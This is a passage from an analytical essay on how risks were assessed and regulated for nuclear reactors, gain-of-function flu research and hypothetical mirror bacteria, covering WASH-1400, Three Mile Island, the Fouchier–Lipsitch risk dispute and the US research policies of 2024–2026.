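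In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the probabilities of the component failures in each sequence leading to it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) summarises the method as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

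Analysts begin by listing initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is one possible accident sequence, and some paths end in a melted core.

To find the chance that a safety system fails, the analysts draw a fault tree, which runs backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If two pumps must both fail, the analysts multiply their probabilities of failure. If either of two faults is enough, they add the probabilities, provided both are small. For each path that ends in a melted core, they then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along the path, and add up the results.

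Suppose an initiating event happens once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can prevent an accident. Each pump fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the frequency of an accident is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year,

or once in ten million years.

Now suppose that 10% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a manufacturing fault. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, which raises the accident frequency to about one in a million years. A third pump would cut the first estimate to one in a billion years but barely change the second, because the shared cause would disable that pump as well.

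In March 1975, a technician using a lit candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables that served several safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

The last step is to estimate the consequences. Rasmussen's team used weather records and census data to calculate the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release size, weather, and population near reactors.

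### What the study found

Congress split up the AEC in 1974, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating the industry. The new regulator, the NRC, published Rasmussen's results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

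The study's estimate was 50 times the one in a million that many officials had assumed. The AEC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the total. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps, and the study supported that argument.

The study was much more reassuring about deaths. It found that the most likely core melt would kill nobody, and that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident that killed 1,000 or more people as a meteor was to kill 1,000 people in a US population centre. But the charts comparing these risks counted only deaths soon after the accident. For a one-in-a-million accident, the study predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. It left society at large to decide what risk was acceptable, which the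 first collider reports did not do.

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of failures with a shared cause was inadequate. The group doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study concluded. On the other hand, the study left out operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, which would tend to make its risk estimate too high. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low.

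The study's charts allowed for its probabilities to be wrong by a factor of five either way. For core melt, this gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The Lewis group thought even this range was too narrow, but declined to say how wide it should be. The reasoning behind the estimate could also be flawed, because a fault tree covers only the failures that analysts think of.

The nuclear industry disputed the size of the problem. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It argues that the Reactor Safety Study's results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary.

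The method worked best for ranking dangers, which doesn't require the absolute numbers to be right. In the report they submitted in September 1978, Lewis and colleagues noted that a valve problem was the largest contributor to core melt in one type of reactor, and that the affected plants had already dealt with it. They also complained that the NRC still paid too little attention to small leaks and human error in its research and regulation.

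### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The instruments did not clearly show what was happening. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. About half the core melted. According to the NRC, the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous radiation.

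The accident combined a small leak with human error, two dangers that the study had ranked highly and that Lewis's group had said the NRC was neglecting. The AEC's 135 days of hearings had focused on a different danger, the break of a large pipe. A useful assessment had therefore existed for more than three years before the accident, but it had led to too little change. Wellock writes that the NRC used the study's insights in its regulations afterwards.

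The study had no good way to estimate the chance that operators would misunderstand an accident and turn down a safety system that was working. Its model also had the containment failing eventually after a core melt, usually because the fuel would melt through the floor. At Three Mile Island the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the result was milder than the model implied. The strong building around the reactor, a traditional precaution, gave protection that did not depend on probability estimates.

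NRC analysts later screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 for near misses and found 52 events that had significantly raised the risk of core damage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

### The estimates and the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had three accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. This count leaves out a few early reactors in which some fuel melted, including the one near Detroit.

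| Basis | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|
| Common belief before the study | 1,000,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study* | 20,000 |
| Record, counting Fukushima as one accident | About 7,000 |
| Record, counting each of the five reactors | 4,000 |

The old belief was plainly wrong. The study's figure looks three to five times too low, but the accident record isn't enough to confirm that. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would still be about 8%. The study also covered only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl was a different kind of reactor.

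Fukushima supports two of the Lewis group's criticisms. The group doubted that earthquakes mattered as little as the study said, and it thought the study had handled failures with a shared cause badly. The tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, much as a shared fault disables both pumps in the example.

A long run without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. American reactors have operated for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. The chance of such a run is about 80% if the rate is one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and still about 32% if it is one in 4,000. No fleet will run long enough to test a claim of one melt in a million reactor-years, so regulators can confirm it only by checking the reasoning and the component data.

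### Licensing and the push for speed

An American company can still apply for a construction permit and then an operating licence, or seek a combined licence for both. For a combined licence, it must describe a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant, and the NRC can compare the estimates with its numerical safety goals. NRC staff check the application, the advisory committee gives an independent opinion, and people who may be affected can contest the licence at a hearing.

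On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. In 1970 the construction permit alone took longer than that on average. The order criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks with too little regard for how its caution harmed the country.

Another order that month set a goal of starting three test reactors by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy chose 11 projects in August 2025, and it authorises them itself, without an NRC licence. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that four reactors had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by the deadline. One of them, Aalo-X in Idaho, did so eight months after groundbreaking. A fifth reactor, built by Oklo in Texas, had reached criticality by early August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test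 reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

Starting with small test reactors is more cautious than ordering 1,000-megawatt plants based on experience with 200-megawatt ones. But Aalo-X ran at "zero power", producing almost no heat. Such a test confirms the physics of the chain reaction and gives little evidence about cooling, the unanswered question in the 1960s. The arrangement also revives an old conflict of interest. The department grew out of the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear power, and it now celebrates meeting a deadline for reactors whose safety it had to judge.

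The NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. Companies may now use results from government test reactors in commercial licence applications. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Strict enforcement of that condition would directly guard against designing reactors by extrapolating from earlier ones.

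A second rule that month sets a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest. Hearings will start while the staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule*, 2026). The technical standards stay the same, but objectors may have to argue their case before seeing the staff's full findings. The NRC also published larger changes as proposals, including a 553-page set of amendments in the summer (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026) and more in September.

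In November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Somebody now has to decide which issues are significant before the committee has looked at them. Sparing experts from rechecking a design they know well makes sense, but the committee discovered the China syndrome while reviewing permits for larger versions of familiar reactors.

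### Does slow licensing cost lives?

The case for faster licensing is that a reactor can't replace coal power until it is approved. Health researchers have estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A 1,000-megawatt reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal power with that death rate would prevent about 200 deaths a year. An 18-month delay would therefore result in about 300 additional deaths.

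The danger from the reactor itself looks small by comparison. Suppose that a core melts once in 4,000 reactor-years, the worst rate in the table, and that each melt eventually kills 4,000 people, about the number of deaths United Nations agencies predicted among the people most exposed to Chernobyl. That is one expected death a year, or 60 over a 60-year working life. If 18 months of extra review halved the risk, it would save 30 lives, but 300 people would die from coal pollution during the delay. In the terms of the growth models, coal pollution is a state risk, and the extra review prolongs it.

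The calculation is correct only if the reactor would replace coal. Gas causes roughly a tenth as many deaths, so if the reactor replaced gas, the same delay would cause about 30 deaths and the two sides of the calculation would be equal. If it replaced wind or solar power, the delay would cause almost none.

Licensing is only part of the delay in bringing new reactors into service. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia spent about four years in review and received their licences in 2012, but construction problems kept them from entering service until 2023 and 2024. An accident can take away far more clean power than a slow review does. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, including those at undamaged plants, and burned more coal and gas in their place.

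Some delays do not improve safety, such as the time an application spends waiting for a reviewer. The AEC's backlog in the 1960s was largely this sort of waiting, because the agency had too few qualified staff. Hiring more would have shortened the queue without removing any checks, but it would not have produced the missing evidence on emergency cooling.

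## Enhanced pathogens: reviewing experiments one at a time

Nuclear regulators let companies build before the safety analysis was complete, but they had seen the plans. In 2011 two teams of virologists revealed that they had made a deadly flu virus more contagious, and no government body had considered beforehand whether anyone should do this. US officials have since tried to review such work earlier, but they still judge one project at a time and depend mostly on scientists to tell them which projects need review.

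### Only publication left to decide

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. People now call such work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

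The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the two papers before publication. The viruses already existed, so the board could only advise on what to publish. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials looked for a way to share those details only with people who had a good reason to have them, but didn't find a workable one.

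In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and hearing from the authors. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revision made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board's main concern was misuse of the papers, so neither vote settled whether a virus might escape by accident. Scientists should have asked that before the experiments, as they later did with mirror bacteria.

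Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped such work voluntarily in January 2012, planning to pause for 60 days. The halt lasted until January 2013, a month before the government published new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who paused before doing the experiments that worried them, the flu researchers paused afterwards, mainly to calm a public argument.

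In 2013, 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to announce their interest in similar work on H7N9, another bird flu. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014), Klotz and Sylvester noted that no international rules existed for deciding whether such projects should go ahead.

Accidents at government laboratories in 2014 changed the politics of gain-of-function research. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at an FDA laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus. In October the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with other funding to stop too. According to an article in Scientific American,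 scientists had started discussing these risks a decade earlier, but the conversation had stalled while the research "steamed ahead".

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

During the pause, two sides published calculations of how often such research would start a pandemic. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) based its calculation on past accidents. American laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the releases infected laboratory workers, but nobody died or infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

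Four of the infections happened at the second-highest level of containment. The record covers 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. The calculation is then

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%,

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They expected a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, depending largely on how deadly the altered virus was.

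The critics' own figures are very uncertain. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats their range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure combines the smaller death toll with the higher probability. Using the lower probability would give 200. The analysis also cites an estimate based on different infection records, which puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. For a laboratory with ten workers, that would be 0.5% to 6% a year, about 50 times the first estimate.

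In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that an average over all laboratories ignored the precautions in his. He began with the same accident record and reduced the risk step by step:

| Reason for the reduction | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one where the critics had counted four | 4 |
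| Ten people have access to his laboratory, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Staff work through gloves in airtight cabinets, have long training and handle animals in pairs | 10 |
| Staff are vaccinated against H5N1 | 2.9 |
| Anyone exposed takes antiviral drugs at once | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
| A quarantined worker meets at most one person instead of about 100 | 100 |
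| The altered virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

Together these steps make a pandemic about 40 million times less likely. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought the critics' death tolls were unrealistic, because a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and the 60% death rate leaves out mild cases that no doctor recorded.

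### What drives the gap

Most of the difference comes from what happens after a worker is infected. The factors in the first five rows of the table reduce the chance of an infection about 2,000-fold, and those in the last three reduce the chance of onward spread 20,000-fold. Some of the largest factors have the weakest support. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training reduced the risk, and assumed a factor of at least ten. He also assumed a hundredfold drop in the amount of virus, though he cited studies of vaccinated and treated patients.

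Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but a single problem can defeat more than one, just as a single flood could disable both reactor pumps. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier estimates that together they cut the risk 500-fold. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they would cut it only about tenfold, and the interval between escapes would fall from 33 billion years to about 650 million. One such flaw would therefore still leave his estimate far from the critics'.

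A more general mistake would matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his estimate, so as with the colliders, most of the risk would come from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, the added risk would amount to between 2 and 1,400 expected deaths a year from each laboratory.

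Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to the first row of the table. If no accident has happened in N laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that allows a rate of up to about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% they started with. They added that laboratory workers had caught viruses in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that most countries under-report such infections. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

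Fouchier is right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own. But his answer applies only to laboratories with the same sealed cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine rules, which are the only ones where he recommended restarting the research. A fair reading of the exchange is that strict precautions probably reduce the risk a great deal, but nobody can say by how much.

In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the biosafety guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with a policy covering all biohazards. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or potential laboratory infection, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). These reports would improve the estimate of how often workers are infected, but would be of little use in estimating how far an infection would spread.

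### From the Gryphon study to the 2017 framework

The government had paused funding to get a risk assessment, which NIH commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon finished it in 2016 and put the chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious a risk as accidents, and multiplies it by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the work is American. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

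Fouchier had argued that nature was the bigger danger, since flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. Nature is the bigger danger on nearly all these estimates, but that justifies risky research only to the extent that the research reduces the natural danger. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, research with a worldwide pandemic risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year would have to prevent between about 0.5% and 24% of the deaths from natural pandemics to offset the deaths it could be expected to cause.

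Supporters said the experiments would show which flu strains to monitor and prepare vaccines against. But according to the article in Scientific American, such predictions were largely untested and had never identified a dangerous strain before a pandemic, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes in ways scientists barely understand.

In December 2017 the US health department adopted a review framework, and NIH lifted the funding pause. The framework applied to projects that officials expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" pathogen likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly. It excluded surveillance and vaccine production. NIH staff decided which proposals met the definition and sent them to a department committee, which advised on whether to fund them.

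The committee reviewed only three projects in its first three years or so. It approved new flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, which the public learned about from journalists. Three reviews could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that the definition missed a lot. Some evidence supports the second explanation. NIH never sent the committee a project it had funded in Wuhan, China, that altered bat coronaviruses. Its staff had judged that the project didn't qualify, and the committee had no chance to disagree. The project's viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so they can't have caused the pandemic.

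COVID-19 also exposed a mistake in the definition. The virus kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. A virus like it might not have counted as deadly enough for review. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that advisers proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House published one policy to replace separate rules for "dual-use" research, whose results someone could turn into a weapon, and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than officials had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

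Whether a project needed review depended on both the organism and the expected result. A project fell into the dual-use category if it used one of a long list of dangerous agents and might, for example, make the agent resistant to treatment. It fell into the pandemic category if it would make a pathogen more contagious, more virulent or better at evading immunity, and therefore capable of causing a pandemic. The scientist in charge made the first judgement, a committee at the scientist's institution checked it, and the funding agency made the final decision. The agency's parent department also had to review pandemic-category projects before they received any money.

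Critics on both sides liked much of the policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but objected that the government would not publish details of the research it reviewed. Scientists who had warned against obstructing virus research were largely optimistic. Universities worried more about the work involved. COGR, which represents research institutions, warned that these institutions would have to find all their affected projects by 6 May 2025, including some that had been exempt because they used only small amounts of toxin.

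### An order, a pause and a ban

On 5 May 2025, the day before that deadline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and, in the meantime, to have agencies suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. It then ended support for projects run by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, the University of Maine told its researchers. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

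The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It drops the list of agents and covers any organism or toxin that could do harm. It bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven results and could seriously harm society. These results include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

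If research "could potentially" produce one of these results, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution must first weigh its risks and benefits and plan changes to keep the work within the rules. The research then goes to a new government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency decides. If researchers find that their work may fall under the ban, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise or report such work can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

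Work may not start until the review is over, but reviewers mainly confirm that a project falls outside the ban. The policy never defines "substantial risk", the criterion that separates banned research from reviewable research, and sets no numerical limit on risk. Benefits for medicine "should be weighed" against the harm, but the policy doesn't explain how that affects a ban. Lipsitch told Science that the policy's effect could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

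The pause was still in force in late November 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue instructions to institutions, though another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the review body and the instructions are both in place. Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, *Immediate*, still advised researchers in late November to watch for NIH's instructions.

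### Projects the reviewers never see

All these rules depend on federal funding. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and the university maintained that the study fell outside the review rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. An institution that takes federal life-science money must now look for such work in its other projects and report it every year. A company or foundation that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous work in the United States would require legislation.

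Funding also gives a government some influence abroad, which it loses when it withdraws the money. If three-quarters of this research takes place outside the United States, as the worldwide estimate assumed, even a perfect American ban would leave most of the risk in place. Other countries might follow the American example, or some of the work might move abroad.

Researchers are also still the first to classify their own projects. The usual justification is that institutions know their own research best (Federal Register, 2014). They do, but the people with the best knowledge also have a grant to lose. The 2026 policy requires funding agencies to check every classification and lets the review body audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. If an agency misses a false negative, the audit has at most a one in four chance of selecting it. Heavy penalties may make scientists more honest,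 or may lead them to avoid borderline research.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which is happening. Some of it is justified, because a full account of a dangerous experiment could help somebody repeat it. But the public argument between Fouchier and his critics was useful because readers could find and challenge each assumption. Under the 2026 policy, the review body will name its members and report on its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. This is more open than the 2017 committee was, but the policy doesn't require anyone to publish a risk estimate.

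Reviewing projects separately also hides their combined risk. In 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year, so the chance that at least one does so over ten years is between 1.4% and 13%. A committee could reasonably approve each project without ever deciding whether the total risk was acceptable.

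### Did the rules stop useful work?

Many infectious disease researchers think the rules already go too far. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease. One of the society's officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The policy includes a commitment not to block essential medical products. But a vaccine project may begin with basic research on how a pathogen evades the immune system, which can resemble the banned work.

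The suspensions support this worry. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Drug resistance is one of the seven results in the policy, so research on how tuberculosis becomes resistant may count as dangerous even though the bacterium is very unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

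Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year. Suppose the suspended projects had a one in 100 chance of leading to a treatment that would prevent 1% of those deaths. Delaying them by 18 months would then result in about 180 additional deaths on average, close to the 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year at the bottom of the critics' range for flu research. A loss of that size might be justified to stop the flu work, but stopping the tuberculosis work prevents far less danger. Even once NIH issues its instructions, each suspended project that still counts as potentially dangerous will need a full assessment and a review that may take 90 days, so few are likely to restart before early 2027.

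## Mirror bacteria: an assessment made before the technology exists

Virologists had already made the contagious bird flu viruses before the US government asked anyone to review them. Mirror bacteria are still hypothetical. The scientists who assessed them in 2024 concluded that nobody should make one, which they thought would not be possible for at least another decade.

### Life with the opposite handedness

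Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

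A mirror bacterium on its own would work just as its natural counterpart does. The danger comes from how it would interact with other living things, because biological molecules must fit together to affect one another. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," as the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala puts it in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Bacteria regularly get through tiny breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't recognise or break down mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Animals and perhaps plants could be vulnerable in the same way. In soil and water, viruses and single-celled predators limit the numbers of natural bacteria. The viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the predators might be unable to eat them.

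### The people who changed their minds

Adamala was one of 38 scientists who published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in the journal *Science* in December 2024 (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The paper summarised a 299-page technical report that appeared at the same time. The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts, and two of its members were Nobel laureates.

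Some of the signatories had wanted to make mirror life. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. The geneticist George Church had imagined mirror humans in a 2012 book, as Braza recounts. Most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, but became worried as they worked through the evidence. That some gave up a goal of their own is a good sign that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right about the biology.

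Louis Pasteur proposed a mirror-image living world in 1860, and in 1992 two scientists, also writing in *Science*, urged colleagues to think about the consequences before anybody created one. Nobody did so thoroughly until the assessment 32 years later. By then, although nobody had created mirror life, the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects working towards it, some as recently as 2019, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

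### Arguing without an experiment

The only direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium, so the group relied on indirect evidence. Immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to trigger a wider response. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably cause the body to make antibodies.

At a September 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), James Smith, one of the signatories, also warned that mirror bacteria might escape several immune pathways at once. People born without just one important pathway often die young. Some nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium might be able to feed on them and grow outside the laboratory. The group compared what would happen next to the spread of an invasive species with few natural enemies.

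To cause a global disaster, mirror bacteria would have to find enough food, compete with natural microbes, enter hosts, evade most of their defences and keep spreading. Each of these steps is plausible. Adamala and colleagues did not estimate the probability of such a disaster, but wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk, IFLScience reported.

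This argument is looser than the one about igniting the atmosphere, which rested on a calculated upper limit. Nobody has calculated a comparable limit for mirror bacteria.

The case against making mirror bacteria can hold, however, even if the warning about them is probably wrong. Suppose a sceptic gives the warning a 1% chance of being right, and accepts that if it is right, an escaped mirror bacterium would kill a tenth of humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, an escape would mean 8 million expected deaths. The main proposed benefit is using the bacteria to make mirror-image drugs, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) points out that chemical synthesis could probably supply enough of those.

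Containment would not solve the problem either. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, much as the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s required weakened *E. coli*. But the bacteria might evolve out of that dependence, or someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose. New drugs might protect some people after an escape, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. Any effective safeguard therefore has to be in place before anyone creates the first mirror bacterium.

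### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to announce that they wouldn't pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing the most important components, and suggested monitoring sales of some of the chemicals involved. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror-image drugs.

| Work | Recommendation in 2024 | What people still dispute |
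|---|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions | Very little |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most of it should continue | Whether the first such cell should be the signal to regulate mirror life |
| A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) | Not among the components to be prevented | Whether it is a red line |
| A complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins | Prevent | How to define and enforce the limit |
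| A mirror bacterium, with or without safeguards | Do not permit | Whether anyone needs a ban yet |

The ribosome is the hardest case. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror version. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argued that it would probably speed up drug discovery dramatically. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body than ordinary drugs because enzymes don't break them down as easily, and they provoke a milder immune response. Researchers are developing dozens of them for cancer, infections and other diseases. The same properties would make a mirror bacterium dangerous, so a rule based on those properties alone would ban the drugs too, even though they can't reproduce as a bacterium can.

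At the 2025 workshop, Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, said that earlier bans had covered too much research. Some laws against human cloning in the 1990s defined cloning so badly that they also covered laboratory work unrelated to making babies. Bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research too, because they counted a fertilised egg as a fetus.

Charo also warned about moratoria with no stated end. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human gene editing called for a halt to some uses until there was a "societal consensus", which they never defined, and Charo thinks this amounted to a prohibition. The 2024 warning has a similar weakness. It allows for reconsideration if "compelling evidence" shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

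### Is the danger real?

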